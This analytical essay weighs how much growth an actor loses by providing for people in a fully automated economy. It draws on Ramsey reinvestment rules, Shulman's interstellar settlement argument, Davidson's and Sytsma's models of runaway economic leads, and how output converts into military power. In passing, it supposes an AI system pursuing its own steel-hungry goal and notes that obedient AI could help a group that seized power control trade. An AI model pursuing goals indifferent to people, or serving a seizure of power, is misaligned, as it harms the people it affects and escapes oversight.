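Neither case describes people very well, since they want more as they get richer, but perhaps only up to a point. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Suppose that it takes exactly ten times, that people want no more than that, and that a fully automated economy starts at today's output and doubles every 12 months.

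One plan is to give people half of output until they have all they want. The economy then doubles every two years, and spending on people reaches its ceiling after 8.6 years, when the economy's output is 20 and its indifferent rival's is about 400. After that, spending on people stays constant. The rival's output eventually settles at 40 times the economy's, which is equivalent to a delay of 5.3 years.

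A more patient plan would hold consumption at four-fifths of today's output until that amount was only a fifth of total output, which would take four years. People would then receive a fifth of output until they reached the ceiling. They would reach it after 8.6 years, as in the other plan, but the economy would by then be two and a half times as large as under that plan, and the final delay would be only 3.2 years. People would have less along the way, receiving 2.4 times today's output in the sixth year instead of 4 times.

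Holding consumption at today's level forever would cause a delay of 2.3 years. On these assumptions, raising the whole world to a wealthy standard adds less than a year to that delay if the government waits until the economy has grown. Most of the delay comes from supporting people in the first few years, when the economy is small.

The ceiling is the weakest part of the calculation. Binder says that his estimate leaves out things that cheap production would make available, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care, and if people's wants grew as fast as output, the fixed-share result would return. But meeting some wants would not take resources from factories. He expects services that people still prefer from other people, such as babysitting, to become expensive relative to manufactured goods, and raising a babysitter's pay uses no extra steel. Households could therefore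 spend most of their money on each other's services while using a shrinking share of the machines.

The amount of growth lost also depends on whom an actor provides for. A rich country that provided only for its own citizens would satisfy their wants much sooner than one that provided for the whole world. So the actor that provided for the most people would lose the most growth, and a state that provided only for a small population might lose almost none.

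### How much a patient planner would reinvest

The plans above were arbitrary. The Ramsey rule gives the best plan for someone who values output only for the consumption it eventually provides. At the best growth rate, such a planner gains nothing by moving a little consumption from this year to a later one. Waiting lets the goods multiply at r, but the planner discounts them at ρ, and they lose further value at η times the growth rate. The two sides balance when r = ρ + η × growth, which rearranges to the rule:

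growth = (r − ρ)/η

In the MIT lecture notes *Endogenous Growth I*, Angeletos derives the equivalent rule in yearly steps for an AK economy. Binder's illustrative figures in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also fit the rule. Allowing for consumption lowers the growth rate there from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, or from 0.95 to 0.57 if factories never stop. The formula gives these lower rates when η is 1.5 and ρ is about 0.1.

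Dividing growth by r gives the reinvestment share, (1 − ρ/r)/η. When r is as high as 0.8 and the planner is patient, ρ/r is close to zero, so the share is roughly 1/η. Binder cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2.

| Share of output reinvested, with r at 0.8 a year | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.02 (patient and secure) | 98% | 65% | 49% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 88% | 58% | 44% |
| ρ = 0.4 (expects to lose power soon) | 50% | 33% | 25% |

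A patient planner who cares only about human consumption would thus reinvest at least about half of output, and nearly all of it if η is 1. This holds even without a rival or military threat, because the machines multiply so quickly that waiting lets people consume much more later.

The benevolent planner reinvests 72% of output, and the dictator who fears a coup reinvests 37%. After ten years, the planner's economy is about 17 times the size of the dictator's. A ruler who wanted only growth and reinvested everything would have an economy about nine times the size of the planner's. Patience may therefore matter more than indifference, although these discount rates are invented and caring governments are not necessarily patient. An elected government that expects to lose office in two years may discount the future as steeply as the dictator does.

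Angeletos shows that the planner's problem can have no solution if η is below 1 and the planner is patient, because postponing consumption then always looks better than consuming now. The simple formula also ignores basic needs. In Steger's model, the share of output reinvested is the planner's willingness to save multiplied by the fraction of output left after necessities. If necessities took half of output, a planner willing to reinvest 72% would begin by reinvesting 36%.

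A more important limit is that the modeled economy has no rivals. Competition could lead a caring planner to reinvest more if faster growth would reduce the risk of defeat. It could also lead the planner to reinvest less if defeat is likely either way, because it then makes more sense to let people enjoy what they have.

### Shulman's argument about settling the stars

An actor that wants more happy people, and not only richer ones, may never reach a ceiling on what it wants to spend on people. Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* considers this extreme case, imagining two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves wherever they land.

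The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed and turn to welfare once they have reached the last accessible galaxies. Their probes would need extra instructions to do this, which might increase the stored data by a billionth and slow the journey by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Chance differences, such as meteorite impacts and the spacing of the stars, would matter more than this delay.

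In a race without end, even a trillionth would be too much, for the same reason that any fixed share of output eventually would be. Shulman replies that the race ends, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. He also thinks the Eudaimonians would match much of the Locusts' waste. If dismantling a solar system for fuel gained enough territory, the Eudaimonians would do it too, and they would stop when there was little left to win.

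In the comments, one reader objected that this demands much foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to send happiness to places they would never see, or that the probes' goals would survive so much copying. Shulman's post has a good answer on copying, which is that computers can compare duplicates and correct errors far more reliably than living cells can. It is harder to say who would pay. Someone replied that launching probes takes a huge mobilisation of resources, and that Locust replicators are not an exciting cause.

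Carlsmith raises the more serious problem that Locusts that value speed for its own sake might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster. Settlers who wanted to use the galaxy could not copy them without destroying it, and could not bargain with them because the Locusts do not regard the burning as a loss. If attackers also have the advantage in space, the settlers would have to keep arming and might never start producing welfare. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage and put the expected loss to Locusts at about 20% of the value at stake. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have about warfare between galaxies.

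Shulman's argument is persuasive about welfare that can wait, but less reassuring about a contest on Earth, where the people already exist. Instructions for future happiness add almost no weight to a probe, but a living population needs food, shelter and protection throughout the race, and this fixed expense can set a state back several years. A race between states also has no obvious finish, so a government that promised to start spending once it was safe might never decide that it was, whereas a probe would follow its instructions.

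### Who would buy the output

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a personal essay about an economy without human consumers, argues that growth does not in principle require human consumption. It also sets out the historical case for the opposing worry, that if nobody consumed anything, factories would have no customers and growth would stop. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods of remarkable growth driven by investment and government spending, and all those periods ended.

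Growth does not seem to require human consumers. The economy of machines and steel grew by 50% a year without any, because its mills and workshops sold their output to each other. Angeletos's notes include a market version of the AK model in which wages are zero and all income comes from owning capital. It grows as fast as a planner would choose. The model gives every household the same amount of capital, but growth would be the same if a few households with the same tastes owned all of it and the rest had no income.

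Investment booms ended in the past partly because each extra factory added less when there were no new workers to run it. Full automation would remove that cause, but booms could still end because investors had built useless things. When shoppers refuse to buy a bad car, its maker learns that something is wrong. Planners in an economy that sold only to itself would need another way to find out that they were building the wrong machines.

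In a market economy, the change could also cause a slump. Firms that expected to sell cars to families would cut their investment if those families lost their jobs, possibly well before other automated firms were ready to replace the families as customers. This would be a transitional problem, and a government could avoid it by giving people money or by ordering machines itself. Either policy could keep the factories busy, but only the first would help people.

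Someone must still want the growth. An investor may want a larger market share, a government may want weapons or monuments, and an AI system may pursue a goal that needs a lot of steel. A government that cared about its citizens would have less reason to keep building once they had everything they wanted, unless it feared a rival or wanted to help people elsewhere. It might then fall behind because it wanted less growth, even though supporting its people had come to cost little.

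## Judging whether the faster grower would leave rivals behind

An actor that reinvests more keeps pulling ahead only while its rivals grow more slowly. They might catch up by copying its machines, or its lead might reinforce itself until copying no longer helped. Tom Davidson weighed these possibilities in an August 2025 essay for Forethought, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a simulation model of them in 2026. Both are about countries that lead in AI, so we have to infer what they imply for an actor that merely spends less on people.

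### When a lead widens by itself

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one's relative lead stays the same. In Davidson's example, the American economy stays about eight times as large as Britain's.

Superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, works differently. Davidson thinks full automation could cause it, because a country could spend its output on robots and AI systems that enlarge its workforce, and the larger workforce would produce still more output. He illustrates it with this equation:

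Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The equation makes an economy's growth rate equal to k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose that k is 0.05 and that the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1. At first the leader grows at 10% a year and the follower at 5%. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.3, and after nine years they are 20 and 1.8. The leader started out twice as large and is now eleven times as large. (In the tenth year the equation makes the leader's output infinite, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth.)

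The follower takes ten years to reach the leader's starting size, and it stays ten years behind throughout. The ratio between their sizes widens because growth speeds up, so output multiplies by a larger factor over ten years. In another of Davidson's examples, one country is 50% larger than another, which at today's 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until both countries doubled their output every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large.

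All this assumes that each country must develop its own technology. If growth speeds up because of inventions that everyone can use, it speeds up everywhere at once and the ratio stays the same. Davidson spends much of the essay on reasons countries might not follow separate paths.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the same AI at the same time and the United States cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

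He thinks leading in AI could take the United States or China past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. A similar eightfold increase in output relative to the rest of the world would raise the United States' share to about 72%, or China's to two-thirds. Britain's rise is a weak basis for a forecast because it took four centuries, started from a tiny share, and still left Britain far below half.

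A group of allies might reach more than half of world output more easily than a single country. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already produce more than half, but the shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%, so the group would fall below half if any one of them left.

No country makes everything it needs. Chipmakers around the world depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and a leader that stopped trading would have to work out how to build them itself. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut every country's output to a third. A leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would then still be ahead. He thinks a gradual withdrawal is more likely, and that a leader might use the threat of leaving to win terms that preserve its lead. If economies double at least once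 a year, they would soon recover from even a large loss.

That argument depends on everyone losing the same share of output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. The leader's growth could also slow, since in von Neumann's model the scarcest good limits the growth of all the others. In the comments under his essay, Davidson adds that a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the leader's nearest rival.

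### Whether rivals can copy the leader

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology diffuses, or spreads from its inventor to others. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, and this helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing time. Rivals can also learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

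Companies would spread the technology for profit. If American firms had the best AI, they could earn a great deal by advising manufacturers in, say, Germany, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. The German manufacturers would build robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer, because foreigners would learn from each sale how to make the product.

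Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also manage it, since obedient AI systems could let it control the whole country's trade. In normal times, American firms would resist losing the sales, and many voters would dislike shutting out other democracies and becoming poorer as a result.

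Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the comments that diffusion would become too slow to matter. Engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a foreign product and start producing their own version. This would take just as long if the leader were advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, so the copy would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Leaks would also stop once AI systems did all the sensitive work, because human spies could not get those jobs. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

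Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo expected that an AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow at reverse engineering. Davidson partly agreed, guessing that six months at that pace might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expects software progress to slow eventually, which would let followers get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with many years of factory-building still to come. Kokotajlo expects the factory-building to overlap with the rapid software progress, so that the leader would already own most of the useful factories by the time followers caught up.

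Whether Davidson or Kokotajlo is right depends largely on how quickly factories double. If robots and factories double every year, a six-month head start gives the leader 1.4 times as many as its rival. If they double every month, it gives the leader 64 times as many. Binder and Forethought estimate that doubling would take roughly one to two years at first, which supports Davidson. Kokotajlo is persuasive about software secrets, but his conclusion about whole economies holds only if factories multiply much faster than anyone has shown to be possible.

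### Splits in the winning bloc

If a bloc outgrew everyone else by trading only among its members, some of those members could later be left behind in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

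Davidson doubts that the fear would stop them. Some groups take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, and AI might help members make promises they couldn't break. He finds two other answers more convincing. Members may share an ideology, such as a belief in democracy, that gives smaller groups no reason to leave, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

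A reader questioned the answer about governments, asking what would give a government the power to hold a few owners together if they owned nearly everything and it no longer needed the population. The objection seems strongest against a bloc of rulers who care only about themselves, because they also lack the shared ideology.

### Claiming resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country could use a temporary lead to claim the rest.

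Claiming resources in space might make a lead permanent. If a country reached 90% of world output through better technology, it would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up, unless it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime. Claiming resources might also enlarge the lead, but only if the strongest country could take more than its share, for example because the first to arrive keeps everything. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take over 90% of the resources. The others would have good reason to resist, although the leader might persuade them that it would respect their independence on Earth.

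In a contest between caring and indifferent actors, the more worrying possibility is that a lead becomes permanent. A lead that would otherwise fade could last forever if an actor happened to hold it when the solar system was divided up. But increasing energy use a billionfold would take about 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. For most of that time, the leader would be claiming sunlight it could not yet collect, and it would have to keep rivals from taking it.

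### A company that outgrows the world

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's useful thinking, but it would still need physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of that, far more than any company could buy.

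So the company would have to start small and multiply its machinery. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If the machinery doubles every month, it is worth $512 trillion by the end. If it doubles every year, as he estimates it would just after human-level AI arrives, it is worth only $1.7 trillion.

Davidson calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. He later raised his estimate of its chances, because the company would not need such fast machinery until the burst of software progress had ended, and by then its AI would be much better at designing robots. A company would also find it easier than a country to block diffusion, because it could refuse any sale that would help its competitors. But its government would have strong reasons to step in. The company's advantage would come from its monopoly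 on AI. The calculation does not include the money it would save by having no citizens to feed.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's argument shows what could happen without saying how often. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, explores that with a mathematical model. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in the time that matters. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and it tracks only the gaps between them:

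- the technology gap, x, in how good their AI is
- the deployment gap, z, in how widely their economies use it
- the hardware gap, h, in chips, data centres and power
- the capital gap, κ, in all other machines and buildings

Each gap is a natural logarithm, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much and a gap of 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The income gap, y, combines them:

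y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z)

Once any head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λₓx + β × (the deployment gap that hardware allows)

change in z = ρx + λ_z z − (a penalty if deployment outruns hardware)

change in h = μy + λₕh

The λ terms describe how quickly each gap would grow or shrink if the other gaps didn't affect it. A λₓ of −0.14 means copying halves a technology gap in about five years. A positive λₓ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The other terms describe how the gaps affect each other. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely (β), better AI spreads further through the economy (ρ), and a richer bloc builds more data centres (μ).

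These links can make a lead grow even if each gap would close without them. With plenty of hardware, the lead grows whenever β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z. For example, if the technology and deployment gaps would each close at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own, λₓ × λ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, β × ρ is 0.09, so the lead grows.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly. When hardware is plentiful, the inequality above decides the outcome, and slow capital only delays it. Scarce hardware holds the leader back at first. But if the leader's higher income pays for new data centres fast enough, the shortage later protects its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to do the same. When hardware is scarce and capital is slow, income, hardware, deployment and technology gradually reinforce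 each other.

Nobody knows the values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In every run the leader had a head start between three months and two years. Sytsma used a 100-fold income gap within 20 years as the threshold for extreme dominance, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Lowering the threshold to 50-fold would raise the share of runs that reach it by only about one percentage point.

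| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
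| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closes in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. A longer head start increases the winner's lead but hardly affects whether there is a runaway winner. In the runs where the gap widens without reaching 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

### Why half the runs end in dominance

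Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ, meaning the leader's AI improved itself faster than the follower could copy it. In another 80, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two by learning from wide use. A companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it.

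About half of the runs reached the marker, a 100-fold gap, but that share mostly reflects the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had self-improving AI from the start, and under the model's equations the gap always widens in those runs. Roughly 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about one in 18 of the rest. It is therefore hard to accept the high overall share as a sign, as the post does, that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions".

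The top of that range is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from estimates that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumes that half of that progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. This gives a steady gain of about 0.5 a year. But λₓ multiplies the existing gap, so the gain in the model grows with the gap. The two gains are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

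The likelihood of self-improving AI is still guesswork. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about a 50% chance that software progress alone would keep accelerating, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Even if it did, a lead would widen only if followers were too slow to copy the leader's advances.

### When the follower responds

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could use. One restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. The other limited the leader's foreign markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. In each run that had reached a 100-fold gap, the follower acted when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower.

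| Follower's policy | Runs that avoided a 100-fold gap, with self-improving AI | Runs that avoided it, without self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips and supplies, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Restricting chips and supplies, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Restricting chips and supplies, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limiting foreign markets, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Limiting foreign markets, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
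| Limiting foreign markets, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Once a leader with self-improving AI is five times as rich as the follower, almost nothing prevents the 100-fold gap. Strong restrictions imposed at that point prevent it in only 11.5% of these runs, compared with about 25% if the follower acts early. Without self-improving AI, strong restrictions usually succeed even at that point.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this most strongly in the runs with self-improving AI. In the other runs, strong restrictions worked about as well when the gap was somewhat larger as when it was small, but there are only about 80 of those runs.

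The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, although Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage remains possible if the replacement is imperfect. It has only two blocs, which produce a single good and don't explicitly trade with each other. Savings rates are fixed, so a follower never invests more in response to falling behind. Copying also doesn't get easier as the gap grows, even though a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would turn some of the endless divergence into a very large but finite gap.

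### Mistaking a head start for dominance

A country that is well ahead will not necessarily stay there, though people often assume it will. Sytsma describes a set of scenarios that all begin with the same six-month head start and follow the same path while it lasts. Afterwards, the leader falls back to parity in one, keeps a moderate lead in another and pulls further and further ahead in the rest. An observer who knew only the size of the lead after six months could not tell which scenario was under way.

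It would be more useful to know whether followers are matching each advance faster or more slowly, and whether the leader's advantage in factories and data centres is growing along with its software advantage. The software gap can shrink while the physical gap grows. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that a follower could come close to the best American models, but, as *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out, matching a rival's models does not close a gap in data centres or in how widely businesses use AI.

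### An actor whose only advantage is reinvestment

Suppose two actors start with the same technology and machines, but one reinvests more of its output and so grows faster. The spread of technology threatens this kind of lead much less than it threatens a lead in technology. A follower that copies the leader's robot designs still has fewer robots if it spends half its output on its people. To catch up, it would also have to match the leader's reinvestment share.

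An actor also no longer needs half of world output if growth is exponential and everyone has the same technology. Like the automated charity in Alexander's essay, an actor with a small share could eventually match all the others combined just by growing faster. But it would need to make or buy every essential good throughout that time, and such a small actor could not dictate terms to its suppliers.

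Superexponential growth could turn this steady gain into a runaway lead. If two actors start out equal in Davidson's equation and one reinvests half as much, the other's output grows towards infinity before the slower one's has doubled. A temporary delay would also matter more. A state that is 2.3 years behind because it supports its people has a fifth of its rival's output if economies double every year, but about one six-hundredth if they double every three months. These results require each actor to learn only from its own production. If what they learn spreads, growth speeds up for everyone, and the actors differ only in how much they reinvest.

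Reinvestment also matters more at some stages than at others. Davidson and colleagues expect a burst of software progress to favour whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, and saving more would do little to change that within a few months. It would matter more later, when progress depended on building chip factories, mines and power stations. They suggest authoritarian countries might do well at that stage, partly because they might sustain higher savings rates. But they expect power to be most widely spread then, since so many countries own part of the industrial base.

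Sytsma's model offers less support for the worry than its dramatic results suggest, because it never tests a difference in savings. Where capital adjusts quickly, investors supply whatever is profitable and a bloc's own savings rate plays no role. Where capital adjusts slowly, Sytsma assumes that both blocs save at the same rate. If one bloc saved twice as large a share and nothing else differed, the same equations would make it only about 35% richer in the long run, because ordinary capital has a weight of just 0.3 in output. (The model has no counterpart to the AK economy, in which extra reinvestment raises the growth rate permanently.)

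A 35% lead could still set off a runaway advantage if the feedback between income, hardware and technology were strong enough. But so could any other lead, and the largest two-year head start that Sytsma considers gives the leader about a sevenfold lead in technology before any feedback begins. With feedback that strong, a generous state that automated first would probably beat an indifferent one that saved more but started late.

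## Judging how much military power extra output would buy

Higher output gives a state a military lead only if it uses some of that output for weapons, converts factories to make them, delivers them to where the fighting is, and has people or machines that can operate them. The lead can disappear at any of these steps. If one state produces four times as much as another but devotes 5% of its output to weapons while the other devotes 20%, both add weapons at the same rate. If the smaller state's weapons are also better, its military power grows faster.

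Small attack drones show how loosely a country's arsenal depends on its economic output. Ukraine's defence ministry said in early 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year. The United States, whose economy is more than a hundred times as large, planned late in 2025 to field tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. This doesn't make Ukraine the stronger power, because the United States was not fighting for survival and had aircraft carriers and bombers that Ukraine lacked. Ukraine built its drone supply under attack, with many parts from China, and needed trained pilots to fly most of the drones. Binder notes that language models can already fly drones, so a shortage of pilots may not limit armies for much longer, though a shortage of motors still could.

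### Arms now or factories now

Suppose two states each start with an output of 100 per period, and a period lasts about two years. They can turn a unit of output into a weapon or invest it in factories, which adds three units to output in the next period. A state that puts everything into factories quadruples its output each period, or doubles it every year.

| Plan | Weapons after the first period | Weapons after the second period |
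|---|---|---|
| Only weapons in both periods | 100 | 200 |
| Only factories, then only weapons | 0 | 400 |
| 34 weapons and the rest factories, then only weapons | 34 | 332 |

The state that builds only factories ends up twice as strong as the one that builds only weapons, but it is defenseless for two years. The number of weapons it needs early on depends on how far an attacker must outnumber a defender. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If that applied to whole arsenals, 34 weapons would hold off 100, and building them early would shrink the growing state's final arsenal by only about a sixth. If an attacker needed only equal numbers, the state would have to match all 100 weapons and couldn't grow at all.

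Conversion time matters just as much. If the state that builds only factories spends half of the second period converting them, it makes 200 weapons and loses its advantage. Robots that can switch tasks with new software might shorten the delay, though a plant that makes excavators would still need different tools to make missiles. But the weapons the rival built in the first period may be obsolete by the second, which would favour the growing state.

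This example leaves out the consumption that a state providing for its people can cut in an emergency. The state can then use the freed capacity to make weapons while its investment continues. A state that already reinvests everything has no consumption to cut, so every weapon it makes slows its growth.

### Production in the Second World War

The usual evidence that production wins wars is the American mobilization in the Second World War. The United States raised military spending from under 2% of its output in 1940 to about two-fifths in 1944. In 1944 it built about 96,000 military aircraft, while Germany built about 40,000 and Japan about 28,000. By the end of the war it had about 12 million people in its armed forces.

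The United States also had time to convert its factories to military production, because the Atlantic and the Pacific protected them. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and needed about three years to reach its target of a bomber an hour. An economy that doubled annually would grow eightfold in three years, so a state that took that long to convert could lose the contest.

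France did not have that protection. Britain and France together had a larger economy than Germany in 1940, but France fell in six weeks. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had invested twice as much.

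The war also shows that a country with a larger economy can fail to coerce a smaller one. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to pressure it into giving up its conquests. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor instead, choosing to fight before American shipyards made its position hopeless. The threat of American industry did not make Japan back down, even though that industry was enough to defeat it. Defeating a country takes weapons and time, but coercing it depends on what its leaders believe, how much they value what is at stake, and whether they think giving in would make them safe.

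### Measures of power and the outcomes of conflicts

Statistics on many conflicts also give little support to simple comparisons of size. Political scientists usually measure relative power with the capability ratio, which combines population, steel production, energy use, troops and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. A measure they built from the same data using machine learning predicted outcomes about ten times better. So material resources do help predict who prevails, but combining them into one ratio loses most of that information. Many of these disputes are threats or skirmishes that never become wars, however, and size might be a better predictor in long wars that depend on production.

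Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that population and GDP are misleading measures of national power because they count a country's assets without its liabilities. He subtracts the liabilities to get net resources, which makes countries such as China look weaker than their total output suggests. Rulers indifferent to human welfare might cut one liability by refusing to pay to keep their population alive, but this could increase another, the cost of policing an angry population.

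Beckley's earlier work put more weight on economic development. As the Wilson Quarterly (2010) described it, a poor country can spend heavily on its military and still be no match for a rich one, because it lacks tools and educated leaders. Once he accounted for income per head, democracy and Western culture did not explain differences in military power, and democracy seemed to weaken countries. These findings are a weak guide to automated states. Income per head predicts military skill today because rich countries have trained people and advanced equipment, but if machines had the skills, a state could be militarily strong while its population was poor.

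Nobody has a reliable formula for turning such measures into forecasts. According to a post by the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat history, the military analyst Stephen Biddle considers the main approaches all plausible but unproven. He says no one has found empirical support for the three-to-one rule or for Lanchester's equations, which predict losses from the numbers on each side. This evidence doesn't support claims that a particular lead in output guarantees victory.

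### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder's claim about military power is most plausible when only one side has automated. He writes that a small country with automated factories could outgun a far larger one that still relied on human workers, because the small country's arms plants would need no staff. That seems right for weapons that factories can mass-produce, such as artillery shells and drones.

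His figure of four times the production for a two-year head start applies to two states that have both automated, where the advantage is less certain. If output doubled every 1.7 years instead of every year, as it might without fossil fuels, the lead would be only 2.3 to one. To have the same lead in arms, the leader would also have to spend at least as large a share of its output on them as the follower. A frightened follower could raise its share, as the United States did after 1940.

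A caring state that spends a fixed amount on people could fall behind by similar ratios, two to one if the amount is half its initial output and five to one if it is four-fifths. The three-to-one rule is about a single point on a front. If it also applied to whole economies, the state spending half could defend itself, but the one spending four-fifths could not. Whether a caring state could defend itself therefore depends on how attack and defence work at scale.

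A topic list for the Forethought podcast includes the claim that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage and military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double, and today's armies improve enormously over that time. But an automated economy could double just by building more copies of the same robots. That would give it twice as many of the existing weapons, which is a much smaller advantage than having weapons from 30 years in the future. The claim is more plausible if the larger economy also does twice the research and keeps the results secret.

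### How attack and defence change as both sides invest

The balance between attack and defence has several meanings, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single overall verdict on which side the balance favours is very useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe's definition suits a contest of production. They treat an attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D. The balance is the ratio of D to the smallest A that achieves a given degree of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack, and the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

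Their model of an invasion has a front with N points where the attacker might strike. At any point, the attacker needs B times the defender's force to break through, and neither side can usefully pack in more than M. The defender doesn't know where the blow will fall, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as many points as it can. At each full point, the force that gets through is:

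M − B × D/N

If this is negative, nothing gets through. The table uses ten points, a maximum of one unit per point and a required ratio of two to one.

| Defender's total force | Force that breaks through if the attacker has an equal force | Force that breaks through if the attacker has four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

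Growth on both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps in a thin line, and later helps the defender, who can cover the whole front. The last row matters most for a state that a rival is outgrowing. Once the defender has five units, even an attacker with four times as much force can't break through, because it has no room to use the extra force. The force needed to cover a border doesn't depend on how large the attacker has become, so a caring state that grew more slowly could still build enough.

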